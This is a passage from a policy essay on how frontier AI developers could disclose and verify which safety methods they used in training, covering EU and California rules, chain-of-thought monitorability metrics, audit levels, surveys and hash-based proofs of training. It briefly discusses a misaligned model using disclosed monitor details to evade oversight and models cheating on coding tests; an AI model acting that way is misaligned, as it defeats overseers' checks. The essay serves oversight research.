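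The Code also calls for developers to involve independent evaluators in some cases and give them appropriate access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited information and little time. A company could follow the Code and still let its evaluators see only the finished model.

Very little of this information has to reach other researchers. The AI Office must protect trade secrets in the documents it receives. Signatories of the Code publish a summary of a model report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary includes a high-level description of safety measures, which might be no more precise than the training section of a system card.

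Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require a developer to give the public a list of the safety methods it used in training. EU officials can obtain something close to such a list, but California officials mostly receive the developer's own view of its risks.

### Early compliance

OpenAI has combined much of its response to the two laws in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes one process for assessing and reducing both California's "catastrophic" risks and Europe's "systemic" risks. This saves the company work and gives readers one document instead of two. The framework mainly explains how OpenAI makes decisions about risk, so a reader would still need the system card, or a better source, to find out what OpenAI did to a particular model.

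Developers were slower with the one EU document that must always be public, the summary of training content. They have had to publish it for new models since 2 August 2025, and have until August 2027 for models already on the market. In March 2026, leading developers had still not published these summaries, and the AI Office could not yet impose fines. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-6 Astra in September, a month after the power to fine took effect. The timing suggests that the lack of fines contributed to the delay, though one company's summary is weak evidence for this.

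Developers filling in the Commission's template for these summaries mostly describe where the data came from. They also give a general description of how they avoided or removed illegal content, such as by blocking certain websites or using classifiers. This would include measures against child abuse material. But much of the text that could help someone build a biological weapon is legal and appears in ordinary scientific journals, so a developer can complete the template without revealing whether it filtered out any of that text.

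## Proposals for disclosure that would make uptake measurable

A developer could answer most questions about its use of a safety method in a sentence or two. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to get developers to give these answers and let somebody check them. All the proposals have to deal with the reasons for secrecy, some of which are good.

### The case for secrecy

Developers run many expensive experiments to find out which data, rewards and order of training stages produce a good model, and a rival that reads the results gets them for free. Even small details can reveal a developer's plans. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that details about a model's family could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. Figures showing a shift of computing power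 towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own research.

Telling only evaluators reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Each extra copy of a training record also increases the risk of theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

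Rivals can copy a model's behaviour as well as its design. If a developer published raw chains of thought, competitors could train their own models on them. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept this as a legitimate reason to limit access, along with the risk that the reasoning contains dangerous information omitted from the final answer.

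Disclosure would also help attackers. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon would like to know which classifier screens the conversation and what triggers it. A misaligned model could use the same information to evade its monitors.

Disclosure could also create legal trouble for developers. If a model helped someone carry out an attack and the victims sued, a public record that the developer knew of a safety method and chose not to use it would be useful evidence against it. That would make the developer easier to sue than one that had published nothing.

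Perhaps the best argument for secrecy is that disclosure could make models less safe. The Frontier Model Forum made this argument about raw reasoning in a January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which shares its title with the 2025 position paper. A company that expects to publish its models' reasoning may feel pressure to train them to make it presentable, which would spoil its value as evidence. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar risk in internal governance, where a company that has to publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them.

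### Naming a method without giving away the recipe

Most of these objections apply to disclosing a method's recipe, not its name. To copy Anthropic's inoculation prompting, a rival would want the wording of the prompts, the list of environments that used them, and the experiments behind both. From the name alone, the rival would learn only that Anthropic thought the method worth using. That might save the rival some experiments, but if the rival then adopts a safety method that works, the public benefits even though Anthropic loses a small advantage.

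A company has more to lose from disclosing a safety method that also makes its models more capable, as inoculation prompting did in one of the coding experiments by Wichers and colleagues. Even then, it could safely publish the percentage of a training run that used the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for exposed reasoning, because a percentage doesn't reveal the size of the run.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Revealing that a developer used Constitutional AI generally doesn't expose a weakness, but revealing how it set up its monitors might. By this standard, a developer could safely name at least four of the six methods: filtering pretraining data, training on written principles, hiding the chain of thought from the reward function, and inoculation prompting. It should still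 keep some details private, such as the full list of documents it filtered out, which would show anyone who wanted to build a biological weapon what to read.

Scanning training runs is a less clear case, because an outsider can't evade a scan that finished months ago, but a future model might learn what to avoid from descriptions of the scanner in its pretraining data.

Even disclosing that a developer uses activation monitors on live conversations could help an attacker, who could practise against similar monitors on an open-weight model. Disclosing that it doesn't use them might help more, since the attacker would know there is one fewer defence to beat. OpenAI evidently accepted this risk for GPT-6 Astra, because its system card mentions using activations to block harmful answers. A more cautious developer could tell a regulator or evaluator now and publish the information when it retires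 the model.

The liability problem is harder to solve by making disclosures less specific, because even a bare "no" would help a plaintiff. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would pair conditional protection from lawsuits with mandatory disclosure about training, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The protection would remove a reason for developers to stay silent, but it would also weaken one of their reasons to be careful.

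### What companies could publish

The April 2026 framework by Charnock and colleagues covers models that a developer uses internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or writing training data, whether or not they are also publicly available. The developer would state which safety mitigations are in place, how it stress-tested them, and how the model scores on tests of misalignment and monitorability. It would publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly, so researchers might see a company start or stop using a method between model releases.

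Researchers would get a list of methods for each model, which is more than most system cards offer. But "What safety mitigations are in place?" is an open-ended question, so a method missing from the answer would be as ambiguous as one missing from a system card. Only a fixed list with a yes or no for each method would remove that ambiguity. Also, most of the examples of mitigations, such as monitoring outputs and requiring human approval, apply to finished models rather than to training.

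For one question in the framework, developers would report what proportion of the changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews. This is closer to the information a study of uptake needs. If a company can count reviewed changes, it can probably count the training episodes that used a given method.

Davies and Bearman focus on the chain of thought. Davies and Oliver Guest presented an earlier version of the proposal in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Developers would report four measurements for each model:

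- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer.
- **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions.

No single test covers faithfulness, so developers would report several. In one, a tester rewords the model's reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and lets the model continue. If the model then does worse, the exact wording probably carried information that a reader couldn't see.

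Developers would also give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning. In the November version, Davies and Bearman added access to relevant details of the model's architecture, because a model that can reason at length without writing its reasoning down may produce readable text that leaves out most of it.

At least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has already reported each of the four measurements, but the November audit rated all three companies as complete only on uplift and partial on everything else. Their methods also differ too much for readers to compare the scores directly.

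These measurements describe the state of the reasoning but not what the developer did to it. Davies and Bearman also considered asking developers about training. They listed 21 possible disclosures and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative it would be, whether outsiders could verify it, and how likely developers were to agree to it. The table shows some of the results.

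| Possible disclosure | Informative | Verifiable by outsiders | Total out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the raw reasoning | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Detection | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Naturalness | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Uplift | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Details of RL environments | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Training pressure on the reasoning | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Training pressure received the highest score for informativeness but ranked near the bottom overall, because outsiders can't check it and developers consider it very sensitive. The scores are the authors' own judgements, though they consulted about ten researchers on the highest-scoring measures. Training pressure may deserve a higher ranking, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on it, and OpenAI built a program that collects them automatically. Embedded evaluators with access to training episodes could also check such figures, even though the public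 can't.

Without information on training, a bad score has many possible explanations. GPT-6 Astra's drop in monitorability, for instance, may come from its design. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that Astra has a "looped" architecture, which would let it do more reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not definitely confirmed this. A researcher who concluded from Astra's scores that OpenAI had stopped protecting the reasoning could easily be wrong. The scores would be far more useful alongside a statement of what the developer did in training.

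Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle at which someone has to make a judgement that science alone can't settle. Developers would have to record what they decided at each point and the principles behind the decision, but would remain free to decide as they liked.

One of her examples comes from the tests of Astra's dangerous capabilities. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one, which is defensible, but it doesn't describe this in the card as a choice between two kinds of error.

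A list of this kind would make silence more informative, because leaving a required entry blank would be a visible refusal to answer. Developers could also use it to explain why they rejected a method, for instance because it made the model slower or less useful. But a developer could explain its reasoning about data filtering at length without saying how much text it removed, so the list would also need numerical questions.

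A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in March 2026, H.R. 8094, would require developers of large models to publish their training methods, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the Federal Trade Commission would set the requirements with help from other agencies. If the commission asked for "training methods" in general, developers would probably supply paragraphs like those in today's system cards.

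### What auditors could confirm

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many important details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose regular audits by independent experts with access to non-public information. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's results.

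| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about training | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Formal statements by the company and an overview of mitigations | The company is mistaken or lying |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and data, and interviews across several teams | The problem lies outside the sample, or the company hid it |
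| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the training data, detailed logs and the right to examine anything | The company compromised the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company found a completely new way to cheat |

The costs are loose estimates that Brundage and colleagues made with "very high uncertainty".

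At AAL-1, a small team tests one system through an interface like the one customers use, interviews key staff about governance and largely accepts what the company tells it. An auditor at this level could report a developer's formal statement on whether it used inoculation prompting, which the developer might not otherwise disclose. The audit wouldn't catch honest mistakes in that statement. For example, an AAL-1 auditor would normally accept a statement like Anthropic's first answer to METR about Claude Opus 4, that pressure on the reasoning was negligible.

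At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. For a study of uptake, the samples of training data matter most. A random sample of 36 RL episodes would probably reveal an error as common as the one in Mythos Preview. Auditors could also search a sample of the pretraining data for well-known papers on dangerous pathogens. Finding several would show that the filter had failed or never existed, but finding none in a small sample would be only weak evidence that the filter worked.

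An AAL-3 auditor could measure the share of training that used a method instead of estimating it from a sample or taking the company's figure. The auditor stays for years, sees major training decisions as the company makes them, and is paid by someone other than the company. Accounting for all the company's computing power would make it hard to hide a major training run. Without that accounting, the company could show auditors a carefully documented run and then train the model further in private.

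Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations in which one side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect data centres at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Finding out whether companies use inoculation prompting would require far less scrutiny.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, if significant investment began soon. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic seems to provide much of the depth of AAL-2, though METR's task is to assess risk.

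Auditors mostly check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice, so even a thorough audit may not cover a method that none of these mention. Audits would measure uptake much better if developers first filled in a standard record for the auditors to check.

### A confidential survey of a few companies

Software companies face a similar conflict, since a list of a company's security practices could help both its rivals and its attackers. For the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), assessors interview each company about a fixed list of security activities, but the published report gives only the number of companies that perform each one. Because more than a hundred companies participate, a reader who learns that 70% of them perform an activity can't tell which ones do.

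A confidential survey of AI companies could get franker answers than one that names its respondents. For its *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute invited each company to showcase its practices for a panel that would grade it. A company being graded has little reason to volunteer that it skipped something. Answering "no" would harm it much less in a confidential survey that published only totals.

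The trouble is that there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five take part, and each has an 80% chance of using some method, independently of the others. The chance that all five give the same answer, which would expose every one of them, is

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 33%.

With a hundred companies, this would practically never happen.

Other totals can also reveal individual companies' answers. If four of the five companies say yes, the one that said no learns that the other four use the method. Readers outside that company can combine the total with public statements. For example, Anthropic has already disclosed that it used inoculation prompting, so a total of one would reveal that no other participant did. Cryptography could hide the individual answers even from the people running the survey, but it couldn't prevent readers from making these deductions from the total.

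Survey researchers sometimes protect respondents by adding random noise to their answers. Each company could secretly toss a coin and answer truthfully if it landed heads. If it landed tails, the company would toss again and let the second coin decide between yes and no. Nobody could be sure that a particular "yes" was true. On average, a quarter of the companies would say yes because of the coins alone, so the researcher would subtract 25 percentage points from the observed share and double the result. For *n* companies, the standard error of this estimate is √(0.75/*n*). That is a tolerable 8 percentage points or so for 120 companies, but for five it is about 39 points, which makes the estimate useless.

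The organisers could include thirty smaller developers so that the totals reveal less about any one company, but the totals would then no longer describe the frontier. They could also publish only the average number of methods each company used. An average of four out of six, for example, would protect the companies fairly well but wouldn't show which methods were common.

A more promising approach is to give a government the named answers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes something similar for the automation of AI research. The proposal covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research.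 They would report auditable measures, such as shares of computing power, and use their own estimates only as a supplement. The government would publish combined figures, and the public would also get summaries of the section on safety and oversight.

ARI's reports wouldn't cover safety methods in training, but a regulator could add a page on them. The published totals would have the same problem as the survey, since ARI expects its rules to cover only a handful of companies. Approved researchers could instead analyse the named records in a secure room and publish their results after officials had checked them for confidential information. National statistics offices already allow this with confidential business data.

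### Proving a fact about a training run

Cryptography could let a developer prove something about its training without publishing the training data. Brundage and colleagues list "proof of training" among the tools for AAL-3 but don't set out a design. A basic version relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from files. Changing a single character changes a file's hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash.

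Suppose a developer wants to prove that its reward function had no access to the chain of thought.

1. Before training starts, the developer gives an auditor hashes of the training code and reward functions. The auditor can't read the code, but the developer can no longer swap it for another version unnoticed.
2. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. It sends the auditor a hash of each snapshot and of the episodes used since the last one. This divides the run into, say, 10,000 segments.
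3. After training, the auditor picks 60 segments at random. The developer couldn't have known which ones to tidy up.
4. In a secure room, the developer opens the files for those segments, and the auditor checks that they match the hashes.
5. The auditor repeats the training in each segment, starting from the earlier snapshot, and checks that the result is close to the later one. It will rarely be identical, because large groups of chips don't perform calculations in exactly the same order every time.
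6. The auditor checks what the reward function received in each segment, confirms that the final snapshot matches the released model, and publishes only the result.

If at least 5% of the segments broke the rule, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor could also use the same sample to estimate the share of training that had inoculation prompts. However, the scheme can't prove that a method worked, and someone still has to decide what counts as an inoculation prompt. It also assumes that the auditor would notice if the developer had made up the episodes. This is harder in RL than in pretraining because the model writes the episodes during the run.

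Repeating 60 of 10,000 segments takes 0.6% of the original run's computation. If the run cost $100 million, this would cost about $600,000, the top of the range for an AAL-1 audit. Storage adds to the cost. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so 10,000 snapshots would fill 20 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Saving only 1,000 snapshots would cut this to 2 petabytes, but each segment would be ten times longer, so repeating 60 of them would cost $6 million.

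Hardware could help with some of this. A chip with a secure enclave, a sealed area that even the chip's owner can't look into, can run a program on secret data and sign a statement of which program it ran. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. The pilot showed that two parties could run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof would go further by proving a statement mathematically without anyone opening the files. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think both tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

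For now, an evaluator who reads a few hundred random episodes would get most of the same information with far less effort. The proof mainly helps readers who trust neither the developer nor the evaluator.

### A specimen record

The developer has to write down something definite before anyone can check it. The table shows what a record for one model and one method could look like. The middle column contains what Anthropic has published about inoculation prompting in Claude Mythos Preview. Both the entry and the model in the right-hand column are invented.

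| Field | Claude Mythos Preview | Model A (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Inoculation prompting | Inoculation prompting, definition 2 |
| Used? | Yes | Yes |
| Stage | Not stated, but apparently RL | RL only |
| Share of training | Not stated | 30% of RL episodes |
| Measured effect | "Helps protect"; no comparison given | Cheating in coding tests without the prompt: 1%, against 4% for a copy trained without the method |
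| How the developer knows | Not stated | A program searched every episode for the prompts |
| Who attests | Anthropic | The developer; an outside evaluator found the prompts in 92 of 300 random episodes |
| Last corrected | – | 3 March |

The entry for Model A is short and doesn't include the wording of any prompt, the number of episodes or the names of the environments. The evaluator's sample gives 31%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is consistent with the developer's 30%.

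Developers asked whether they used a safety method should be able to answer "yes", "no", "don't know" or "decline to say". If a developer declines, researchers still won't know whether it used the method, but they can distinguish a refusal from an oversight. Each record should cover one training run rather than one product.

The measured effect is the most expensive field to fill in, because the developer has to train a second copy of the model without the method. It could use a smaller model or repeat only part of the training run. OpenAI's rerun of the training for GPT-5.4 Instant suggests that developers can make such comparisons at least occasionally.

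Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, draw on decades of work on corporate sustainability reports. They recommend that AI companies use standard topics and formats, keep the same methods from year to year, and publish on a predictable schedule. For these records, this mostly means using one standard denominator for percentages. "30% of RL episodes" and "30% of RL computing power" could describe very different amounts of training, because some episodes are much longer than others.

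### What twenty records would show

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each complete four training runs in a year and file a record for every run stating whether they used inoculation prompting. They report using it in thirteen runs and not in the other seven. Without these records, researchers would have only the twenty system cards, six of which mention the method.

| Question | From system cards | From the records |
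|---|---|---|
| What share of runs used the method? | 30–100% | 65% |
| How much of the average run's RL did it cover? | Unknown | 29% |
| Did use grow during the year? | Unknown | From 40% of the first ten runs to 90% of the last ten |
| In what share of runs did an outsider confirm its use? | Unknown | 25% |

The second row comes from the shares in the thirteen "yes" records. Four developers' runs used the method on 90% of RL episodes, five runs on 40%, and four on 5%. Averaged over all twenty runs, including the seven at zero, that is

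(4 × 90 + 5 × 40 + 4 × 5) / 20 = 29%.

A headline saying that two-thirds of frontier training runs used the method would be true but misleading, because most of the RL was done without it.

Researchers could also find out, rather than guess as they must now, whether one company accounts for most of the growth in a method's use, and whether developers adopt a method soon after it is published or only after a rival adopts it.

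Twenty records would be much less useful for testing whether the method works. Suppose a certain kind of misbehaviour appears in 3 of the 13 models trained with the method and in 4 of the 7 trained without it, or 23% against 57%. If the method did nothing, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The models also come from only five companies, which differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

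The comparisons in the "measured effect" field are better evidence because each one holds the rest of the training fixed. If 11 of the 13 showed an improvement, a result at least that good would occur about 1% of the time if the method had no effect. This assumes that the comparisons are independent and that developers didn't choose whichever test made the method look best. An evaluator could guard against that kind of selection by choosing the test in advance.

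### How the records could mislead

A company could use a method on a handful of episodes just to answer "yes". Disclosing the share of episodes that used the method would expose this, but the company could raise that share by adding a feeble prompt to every episode. The record could then show near-perfect coverage without any clear benefit, as with Ontario's surgical checklists. High coverage with no measured effect should count as weak evidence of protection, and auditors should read some of the episodes instead of just counting them.

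Davies and Bearman try to prevent gaming by specifying what developers should report but not which test they should use. This makes it harder to train a model for a particular test, but also makes the results harder to compare. For a measure of uptake, fixed definitions seem worth the risk of gaming, because a count of training episodes is harder to game than a test score.

Vague definitions would let companies give honest answers that mean different things. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". A company could let a reward model read the reasoning in every episode and still claim to follow this advice, if it thought all else was not equal. Companies could instead report the share of RL episodes in which any code that affected the reward received the chain of thought. A program can measure this,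 as OpenAI's scanner did. The figure would be only an upper limit on the real pressure on the chain of thought, but every company would be reporting the same thing.

Definitions based on what a developer does would also still apply when a method is renamed. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment could share an entry for training on written principles, with a second field for the company's own term. When the list changes, whoever maintains it should publish a table matching old entries to new ones, as medical coders do. Otherwise, a method that had only been renamed might seem to have disappeared. A public body such as the AI Office would be better suited to maintain the list than the developers, who could define each method to fit what they already do.

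Some methods will be too new for the list, and some will be secret. The form could include an "other" field where developers describe unlisted methods in general terms, such as "a change to the training prompts". Researchers would then know that unpublished methods existed and roughly how common they were, without learning how to copy them.

A developer could also lie. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record can be used against them later. The incentive may be stronger for a company that is about to release an important model and would otherwise have to admit that it skipped a well-known precaution. Random audits would help. If 4 of 20 records were false and auditors thoroughly checked 5 at random, they would have a 72% chance of catching at least one. With a single false record, the chance would be only 25%, so the penalty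 would have to be large enough to deter lying even when detection is unlikely.

Honest mistakes have been the bigger problem, at least in the cases that have become public, and heavy penalties for every wrong answer would discourage companies from looking for them. Under ARI's proposal, the government would punish knowingly false statements and failures to keep records, protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and never penalise a truthful disclosure in itself. A private plaintiff could still use the disclosure in court, because ARI would give developers no immunity from other laws.

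The field where developers state how they know their answer is meant to discourage deliberate ignorance. If a company that reported no exposed reasoning also had to write "we have not checked", readers would know not to rank it above OpenAI, which checked and found some.
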